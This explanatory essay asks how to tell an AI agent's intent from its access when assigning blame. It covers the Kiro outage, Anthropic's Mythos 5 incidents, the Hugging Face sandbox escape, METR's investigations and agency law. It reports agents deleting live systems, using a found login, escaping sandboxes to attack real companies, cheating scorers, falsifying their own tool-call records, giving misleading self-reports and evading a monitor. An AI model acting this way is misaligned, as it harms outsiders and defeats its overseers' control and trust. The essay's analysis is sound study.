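An agent's good intentions don't turn its access into permission either. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". In one example from the updated Spec, reported by Clubic, an agent discovers during a task that some tests of AI models are running without supervision. Nobody has told it what to do about this, and though it may well have the access to intervene, it is supposed to stop its work and alert the humans.

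## When do observers mistake access for intent, or intent for access?

An incident investigator usually knows what the agent accessed and what it did there, but has to work out why. The investigator can get this wrong in two opposite ways, by mistaking access for intent or intent for access.

Observers mistake access for intent when they infer a goal from an action that open access and a literal instruction already explain. For example, an assistant might send an email to an out-of-date project list because a manager told it to.

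The second mistake is to blame the configuration and overlook a tendency in the model. Suppose the company has closed the mail account, and the assistant sends the summary through a colleague's login that it found in a file. Deleting the file prevents a repeat on that machine. But if the model tends to work around blocked access, it is likely to do the same at another company where a login is still exposed.

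"Intent" here covers both a goal and overreach, so it doesn't have to involve a wish to do harm.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two months earlier. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

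Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected only a service in one region that shows customers what they are spending, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

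Both accounts of the December outage can be true. The newspaper's sources described which action the agent chose, and Amazon explained why the system allowed it. The agent's choice and its broad permissions were both causes, because the deletion would have failed without the permissions, and the permissions would probably have done no harm if the agent had chosen a smaller fix.

Amazon's answer, that access controls were misconfigured, explains how the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to. An engineer could also have deleted the environment by hand, but colleagues would then have questioned the engineer's judgement as well as the permissions. Few would have accepted misconfigured access controls as the whole explanation.

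The newspaper's statement that the agent decided to delete the environment suggests a motive, but the published accounts don't include the engineer's request or what the agent had seen when it acted. Rebuilding a cloud environment from its saved specification is a routine repair, so the deletion may have been a bad way of doing what somebody had asked. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agent was trying to cause an outage.

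It would help to know how often Kiro picks a drastic fix when a small one would do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is the right sort of comparison, but it gave no figures. The Financial Times's sources also described a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, and one senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is false. If the employee is right, staff already had some idea of how these agents behave, as well as what they could access.

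The Decoder adds that AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and let the engineers make these changes without the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This should prevent similar outages whether or not the agent tends to make drastic fixes, so an end to the outages wouldn't show that the agent was blameless.

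### How Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic first explained its own incidents much as Amazon had, then withdrew part of the explanation. In its July 2026 account, published six days after it found the first three incidents, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It said its models had been told they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It also said they had kept to the task, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Even then, it said that Mythos 5 had gone to less than ideal lengths to publish its package.

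Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) still gives the configuration error as the proximate cause. It adds a second failure, misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed, and describes that behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In July it had relied largely on the models' written reasoning. By September it also had the re-runs with edited evidence, in which what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings did not reliably predict what it did.

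The re-runs also weaken some of the good news from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, and was cautiously optimistic as a result. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. The restraint in the original session may have been luck, and it is a mistake to infer a model's disposition, good or bad, from one fortunate run or one accident.

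Automated monitors can make this mistake too. Anthropic tested one of its own on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. In its reasoning, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted.

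In its revision, Anthropic says its models were too willing to cause harm in order to finish a task. A firewall would only have hidden this disposition. The company still reports no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

Anthropic writes in the assessment that the methods it trusts most are reading the models' reasoning and asking them questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the results. This fits poorly with the regret, since that experience had not prevented the July error. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff, which is useful because Anthropic has so far been judging its own product.

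### Did the models go rogue?

Anthropic looked for these incidents because of one at OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then broken into Hugging Face's systems. Meta later disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Many people concluded from these cases, and from the UK AI Security Institute's, that AI systems were "going rogue".

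Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, disagrees. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose. In her view, talk of rogue AI obscures the decisions of the people who built the agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments. She sees a more immediate danger in people deliberately giving capable agents the means to do harm.

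Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the models are a large part of the problem. Agents from several developers repeatedly took routes their operators hadn't authorized when those routes looked useful. He says the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this but still can't. He adds that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

Mitchell's and Hobbhahn's positions are closer than they sound. A tendency to find unintended shortcuts is itself a disposition, and neither of them needs to claim that the agents had an agenda of their own. But they should expect different behaviour when nobody asks for a hack. If the instruction explains the behaviour, agents doing ordinary work shouldn't try to break out of their environment. Mythos 5 often tried to break out in Anthropic's simulated software jobs, so the instruction is unlikely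 to be the whole explanation.

In the same simulated jobs, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary. This result also counts against the view of Hobbhahn, who told Scientific American in August that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it". The model still took harmful actions in some of the simulated hacking exercises, so Anthropic has reduced the behaviour but not removed it.

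Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs to the internet, and the AI Security Institute had done so deliberately. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that he expected many security professionals to regard the safeguards as "sloppy".

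His distinctions matter for judging intent, because an observer has to attribute to the model whatever the configuration doesn't explain. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET called the problem "a clear design fault" because, he said, models reach the outside world only if people have given them access or the tools to get it. This describes Anthropic's incidents well enough, but it fits OpenAI's poorly, because those models made their own way out through a flaw that nobody had known about.

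Comparing models in the same environment can help observers distinguish access from intent. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reports that OpenAI was testing two models in parallel, and that about 95% of the agents involved came from one of them, an unreleased internal model. This figure may be evidence against the claim in the essay's title. If OpenAI ran similar numbers of agents on each model under the same conditions, the conditions can't explain the difference, but the figure is much weaker evidence if it ran far more agents on the internal model.

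Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that people had failed by relaxing the normal controls and underestimating how well the model would find an unexpected route. The failure, he said, wasn't "that the AI wanted to hack something". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but argues that people who play down the attack for that reason are missing the point. Buckley is probably right that hacking wasn't the goal, but an agent that treats other people's systems as a means to a test score is still dangerous. The newsletter Platformer sensibly argues that the companies can be responsible for what their models do even though they don't fully control them.

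### What an agent's confession is worth

After an accident, people often ask the agent to explain its actions. An agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of a company called PocketOS and, when asked why, replied, "I violated every principle I was given." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that this only reads like a confession. The agent also wrote that it had guessed, though its instructions apparently included a rule, in capital letters, never to guess. It added that nobody had asked for the deletion and that it hadn't understood the command. Gizmodo quotes it as saying it acted on its own to "fix" a mismatch in credentials.

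A log would show whether anyone had asked for the deletion. It couldn't confirm the claim about fixing a mismatch, because that claim gives a motive, and the log can at most be consistent with it. The agent probably had access to both its rules and the record of its actions when it answered. A model that had played no part in the deletion could write most of that confession by comparing the two.

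Anthropic's follow-up questions suggest that models will admit to bias in reasoning that was not theirs. Its researchers showed other models the record of a Mythos 5 session as if it were the models' own, and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias nearly every time. Mythos 5, asked about its own session at the same point, admitted bias in only about 23% of its answers.

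*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. Models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and an angry customer asking what went wrong wants an apology. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with how they had made them. A model that makes a false confession may, like these people, not be lying.

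Agents can also be wrong about plain facts. After Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, it told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data was impossible. According to *Why You Can’t Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself*, the restore function worked when he tried it.

Still, a model's account of itself has some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether one model's explanations help another model predict what the first will do in altered versions of a case. Explanations from every model tested helped, but even those from the best models corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Investigators can therefore reasonably treat an explanation as a lead and check whether the agent behaves as the explanation implies. The same caution applies to flattering explanations. In July Anthropic accepted a model's statement that it had believed it was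 in a simulation, but that statement was no better as evidence than the Cursor agent's statement that it had broken every rule.

### Chimpanzees and "scheming"

A year before these incidents, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute warned against seeing too much intent in AI systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Excitement about this work faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

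Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the study of scheming, where researchers often rely on striking anecdotes. In one well-known example, GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and deceived the worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a control condition. A model given two conflicting goals sometimes follows the one that involves resisting shutdown, but it might waver in the same way between two instructions about which dessert to recommend, so the result alone doesn't show scheming. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempted hacks, although a bad move would look the same. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, however, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its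 games.

Their last complaint is that papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when the experiment shows only that a prompt produced certain text. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us little about the actor's own desires.

Researchers who study scheming have accepted much of this criticism, especially the need for controls when estimating how often a model misbehaves. They have also made two good replies. First, a single case can refute a claim that a model never does something, and stress tests are meant to find such cases. Second, most users meet the same character, the default assistant, so it is fair to ask what that character tends to do, whatever underlies it. It is also hard to define deception without saying that one party is trying to make another believe something false.

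Some of the criticisms do not apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody had written a story to tempt Mythos 5 into deceiving a volunteer programmer, and the programmer was real. The institute reported how many runs went wrong as well as the worst one, and it called the behaviour only "potentially deceptive". In its re-runs, Anthropic changed one piece of evidence at a time, the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. The criticisms apply more to Anthropic's later simulations, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic says the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

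### Apparent autonomy and blame

Experiments suggest that how people assign blame depends heavily on how independent the AI seems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied who had chosen the goal and the method, and asked participants to rate blame from 0 to 100.

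| Who chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Observers shifted blame to the AI once it chose the method. Whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference, although an AI that adopts its own goals would seem much more worrying than one that picks a bad method. If readers of incident reports judge the same way, they are unlikely to distinguish an AI that acted recklessly from one that pursued its own agenda.

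Participants judged the person and the AI differently. When the roles were reversed, with the AI asking for money and a person choosing to hack the banks, the person's blame rating was about 94 and the AI's about 25. In the version where the AI chose the method, Carro and Lagnado also tried describing it as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. This lowered the user's blame from about 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different.

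A second group of experiments seems to show the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described to about 1,800 people a harmful mistake by a bank's lending team, leaving unclear which member had caused it. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human member. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing the AI as less autonomous.

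The results are compatible because the hacking story shows the AI making a choice, while the lending story doesn't say who chose, so people assume the human was in charge. Readers of the Kiro dispute saw both kinds of description. "The agent decided to delete the environment" makes the agent look independent, and "user error" makes it look like a tool. Either wording could sway a reader's judgement without adding evidence about what happened.

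Misplaced blame can also hurt people who had little to do with the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in cases that included an AI system deleting business data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. One juror gave the AI 65% because it deleted data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company that deployed it. Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors who blamed the AI were not much more likely to see minds in the AI systems they used every day, so blaming a machine doesn't seem to require thinking of it as a person.

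Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user got a larger share than before. Part of that increase is expected, because the remaining parties had to take on the AI's share. But in 27% of the judgements, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional increase would explain, and the deployer got less.

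## How can the model's part be separated from that of its permissions?

Mock jurors have to divide fault by intuition, but someone who can rerun the agent can use a counterfactual test to measure how much each factor matters. They change one part of the setup, keep the rest the same, and count how often the harm recurs.

### One change at a time

For an agent that has caused harm, the test involves three comparisons:

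1. **Change the model.** Keep the permissions and the task, and put a different model in the agent.
2. **Change the permissions.** Keep the model and the task, and narrow what the agent can reach.
3. **Change the instructions.** Keep the model and the permissions, and add, for example, a statement of which systems are in scope.

Each setup needs many runs, because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same point.

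Here is an invented example. A company tries two models in its office agent. Narrow access covers the project files and a few approved addresses, and broad access covers everything the manager can reach. The company counts harmful runs per 1,000:

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0 | 10 |
| Reckless model | 20 | 200 |

The company had been using the reckless model with broad access, so it wants to explain 200 harmful runs. If it changes the model first, the number falls to 10, and narrowing the access removes the last 10. The model then accounts for 190 and the access for 10. If it instead narrows the access first, the number falls to 20, and changing the model removes the last 20. The access then accounts for 180 and the model for 20.

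Averaging the two orders attributes (190 + 20) / 2 = 105 harmful runs to the model and (10 + 180) / 2 = 95 to its access. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result. Recklessness alone produces 20 harmful runs and broad access alone produces 10. The other 170 occur only when the two are combined. This is the most important fact in the table, and the average hides it by splitting those 170 runs equally between the model and its access.

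Changing the model would prevent 190 harmful runs, and narrowing its access would prevent 180. Either change would nearly solve the problem, so the company can act without first dividing the harm between the model and its permissions. A company that blames the permissions and a critic who blames the model could both cite a correct figure.

The model's share also depends on the model it is compared with. If the alternative were a middling model that caused 120 harmful runs with broad access, the reckless one would add only 80. Even if a model causes zero harmful runs in 1,000, its true rate could be as high as about 3 per 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

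Adding the instructions as a third factor raises the number of setups from four to eight and the number of possible orders from two to six. It can also change the interpretation of the model's share. If a clear statement of scope cut the 200 harmful runs to 15, much of the apparent recklessness would have come from an unclear task, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.7, which stopped when given a plain prohibition. If 180 remained, the model would be ignoring limits it had been given.

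### Causation and blame in a single case

The counterfactual test produces rates, but an investigator often has one incident to explain. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and several colleagues have developed definitions of causation for single cases. They describe a situation as variables linked by equations, then work out what would have happened if one variable had been different.

In *Responsibility and blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has responsibility 1/6.

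Suppose an agent emails a payroll file to an outsider, and either a different model or a narrower mail permission would have prevented this. The model and the permission each have a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, just as the two fixes in the example prevent some of the same harmful runs. If the agent would have leaked the file through an upload tool when it couldn't email it, the mail permission's responsibility falls to 1/2, because somebody would have to close the upload tool before the leak depended on the mail permission.

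To use this definition, an investigator has to know what the agent would have done without access to email. The obvious way to find out is to re-run the model without that access, but this normally gives a probability instead of a definite answer.

Blame also depends on what someone believed. Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting. A child who pulls a trigger with no idea that this could kill his father may have a degree of blame of zero. An administrator who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a credential would be fully responsible for a leak, and otherwise saw no risk, has a degree of blame of 0.1. Investigators have found it hard to establish what Claude Mythos 5 believes about its surroundings.

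Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add probabilities and costs. Blameworthiness is relative to an alternative action, as *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) also sets out. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and a harm *H*, it is:

max(0, P(*H* | *a*) − P(*H* | *a′*)) × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

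Here *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it costs no more, and *N* sets how much that cost excuses. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives. In the invented example, giving the reckless model broad instead of narrow access raised the probability of harm by 0.18, from 0.02 to 0.2. If narrow access would have cost 10 units more and *N* is 100, the deployer's blameworthiness relative to that alternative is 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162.

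The score uses the probabilities the person believed at the time. A deployer who never tested the agent, and so thought it safe, would get a lower score than one who tested it and then deployed it. To avoid rewarding ignorance, an investigator could instead use the probabilities a careful deployer would have assigned.

### Testing for intention and goals

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention requires even more information. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and it needs the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if the effect on that outcome makes the action worth choosing. The outcome was part of the reason for acting if some other action would have been at least as good had the outcome been certain to occur whatever the agent did.

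Suppose the email assistant uses a colleague's login to send Alice the meeting summary. Researchers can investigate why by changing the situation and re-running the model. If it leaves the login alone when Alice already has the summary, it was using the login to get the summary to her. If it still uses the login when the colleague's private mail has already leaked, exposing that mail probably wasn't the aim. These tests are possible even though nobody can read a utility function out of a language model, and a model may not maximise anything consistently.

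The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which studied the agents' records, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had learned to generate the secret strings that would prove success. They didn't submit the strings because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. They already had the strings when they attacked Hugging Face, so they were probably looking for something else.

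A model's answers about what it would do are unreliable, though they are easier to get. Anthropic asked its internal research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 answers it said it wouldn't attack a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. It usually either argued that the target was simulated or narrowed what it was doing. Narrowing the task may be consistent with what it said, so the 210 answers may not all have been broken promises, but saying it wouldn't attack a real target was a poor predictor of whether it would stop.

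In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure goals directly, by scoring how much better one can predict a system's behaviour if one assumes that it pursues a particular goal. The score requires a list of candidate goals and a model of the environment. It can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions, such as completing a task properly and satisfying whoever grades it, until the two conflict.

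The score is also zero for any outcome the system can't influence. An agent that can't reach payroll therefore scores zero for goals concerning payroll, whatever it would do with access. So a measurement of a model's goals under narrow permissions may not hold under broad ones.

### Nine models in the same sessions

Anthropic came closest to the first comparison when it replayed its incidents with nine models. It restarted three of the recorded sessions just before the original model did something harmful, gave each model the same history, and sampled its next turn. The table shows approximately how often the models did not go ahead.

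| Point in the session | Model that produced the session | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Range across all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package | 23% | 100% | 85% | 23–100% |
| The internal research model was about to attack its target's neighbours | near 0% | near 0% | 75% | near 0–85% |
| Opus 4.7 had just found the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% | 17–82% |

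Within each row, the access, instructions and history are the same, so the differences come from the models. These differences are large enough that the open connection is unlikely to explain everything. But a model's caution also varied between sessions. Opus 5 always held back in the Mythos 5 session but almost never did in the internal research model's session, where the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did best.

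The original models may look worse here than they are. Anthropic picked these moments because the original model had gone on to do harm, and almost any model would look bad if tested only at its worst moments. Each original model was also continuing its own work, while the others were continuing another model's. Anthropic warns that how a model responds for one turn to another model's actions isn't a reliable guide to what it would do by itself.

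A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the session history it is given. Anthropic also restarted the other models from a later point, where the internal research model had recognised a real company. From there, the internal model backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 14% and Mythos 5 in under 1%. The other six models never did. When restarted from an earlier point in the same session, Mythos 5.1 had declined to attack about three-quarters of the time. The two tests measured slightly different things, but the drop fits the momentum effect that Anthropic suspects in Mythos 5.

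Replaying a session from the middle with a new model measures only the difference that model makes from that point on. It leaves out the original model's share in producing the earlier history, which came from both the model and its access. A more cautious model might never have built up that history.

Even a low rate of stopping is hard to interpret. If the internal research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

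### How editing a record changes the result

Editing a session before replaying it can itself change the result. In the same session, Anthropic inserted a sentence into the internal research model's reasoning. The model backed off in every re-run when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and in none when it stated that the internet was simulated. But a neutral sentence also made the model back off more often, raising the rate from 5.5% to 14%. Researchers should therefore compare the effect of an edit with that of a neutral edit.

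When a re-run continues for several turns, another Claude model makes up the results of the tool calls. The further the re-run gets from the original record, the more it depends on that model's predictions of how the real systems would have responded.

Other models also graded most of the outcomes, and Anthropic couldn't check all of their grades by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than single rates, because a grader that is too strict should be too strict in every condition. This is sensible unless the edit also influences the grader. Text saying that everything is simulated could make the same action look harmless to the grader, as it did to one of Anthropic's monitors.

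### Running the whole exercise in a simulation

Starting each run from the beginning avoids the problem of inherited history. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in roughly 30% of runs, against 80% for Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did severe harm in only 21% and 22% of runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than one step in a steady decline in severe harm.

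The models ranked differently in the simulated software jobs, which tested whether agents would try to leave their sandbox. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all of the simulations, but in its chart Sonnet 4.6 did worse here, at 70% against 59% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 was close behind, at 56%. A model's share of the harm in one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its share in another.

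The hacking simulation helps explain why the newer models did less harm than Mythos 5. They concluded less often that their surroundings were fake, and when they did, they were less likely to do something severe. Only the second improvement would help when a model wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

The simulation's biggest weakness is that the models correctly judged that it wasn't real. An automated auditor wrote the messages from supposed humans, and a model may recognise such text as machine-written. A model that causes "harm" after correctly working out that nobody can be hurt has done something less worrying than Mythos 5 did on the real internet. A more convincing simulation would help, but only real access is perfectly realistic, and deliberately testing a model with broad real access would put outsiders at risk.

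Anthropic did less to test the second comparison, in which the model stays the same and the permissions change. Cutting the internet connection would obviously have protected outsiders, so a partial restriction is more informative. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's classifier had instructions not to block. The protection a permission system gives can depend on how the model behaves, which is another reason not to assign fixed shares to the model and its permissions.

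### How METR grades incidents

METR, which is investigating the Claude incidents, has graded a wider set of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines deception as the steps an agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

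Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs.

These scores describe how serious an incident was and can't be used to calculate the model's share of it. An agent can reach the higher tiers of overreach only if it has something to break into and the skill to do it, so the same model with the same tendencies could score much lower in a locked-down environment. The scores are still partly a judgement about the model, because an action counts as overreach only if the agent does it knowingly.

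The incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave, because of how METR selected them:

- **METR's own evaluations (18 incidents).** METR chose the ones it found most interesting in a quick review, from more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating.
- **Public documents (24).** An AI agent searched for detailed accounts. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3.
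- **Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment (2).** They shared these anonymously.

Anthropic's large share of the public incidents may reflect how much it publishes. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7, the model that METR used as a grader. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the collection is more relevant to ordinary use than Anthropic's simulations are.

### What METR's investigations have reported

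METR published its account of the OpenAI attack on August 26, 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Unclear scope is unlikely to be the main cause of the agents' behavior, because the instructions clearly told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and said that other approaches would fail. The agents could set up their message board with only the permissions they needed to install software packages, because the package system didn't keep its users apart. Limiting each agent's permissions separately therefore didn't isolate them. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as intended, which gave many agents a reason to look for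 a way to cheat.

The agents also influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. To estimate this influence, one would have to run the same agents without the board.

METR couldn't separate the model's part from that of its permissions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the agents and closed it even to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR had asked that outside investigators be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigation still established a good deal about what the agents did and the reasons they gave.

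Even the record of what the agents did isn't entirely reliable. About 7% of them falsified some of the tool calls in their own records, so that the command shown was not the one they ran. Anyone who replayed one of these records would start from a false history. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis "very credulous".

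METR's investigation of the Claude incidents could go further, since Anthropic was still able to run the models in September. Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, with an initial term of eight weeks that the two sides can extend, but METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. Its October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was a fairly light assessment based only on the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. METR also published a study of Anthropic in November, but it was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

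## Who is legally responsible when an agent misuses its access?

A court can decide who must pay for an agent's action without working out how much of the harm came from the model and how much from its permissions. Software is not a legal person and can't owe damages, so judges have to attribute its actions to a person or a company. They mostly use rules made for human employees, automated ordering systems, hackers and faulty goods.

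In US law, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which courts often follow. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even when the program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected. But an AI agent can have several users in this sense. For example, a manager types the request, the manager's employer configures the account, and the developer may run the model on its own servers.

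### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent can bind the principal to a contract in two main ways. Agents have actual authority when the principal's words or actions lead them to reasonably believe that the principal wants them to take the action. They have apparent authority when the principal's words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe that they are authorized. For example, a shop that leaves a dismissed clerk behind the counter may have to honour the clerk's sales.

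These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. Software can't consent to the relationship, and nobody can sue it for exceeding its authority. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, which investigators struggled to establish for Claude Mythos 5. A court could instead consider what a reasonable person would have understood from the user's instructions and settings. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on the outsider's belief and the principal's conduct.

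In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, Meta's agent, Muse, sent messages from Robb's own account, so the buyer had good reason to think Robb had agreed to the sale. It is less clear that Robb's standing permission to send messages authorized the sale. If a court accepted the analogy, the buyer could probably hold Robb to the sale whether or not he had authorized it.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an outsider can sometimes infer authorization from an agent's access, but only if the principal made the agent appear authorized. A password that an agent finds in a colleague's file normally wouldn't give it apparent authority, because the colleague did nothing to suggest that the agent could act for them.

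The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs is hard to extend to AI agents because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Someone harmed by an agent therefore usually has to identify a careless person or a defective product.

### Contracts made by programs

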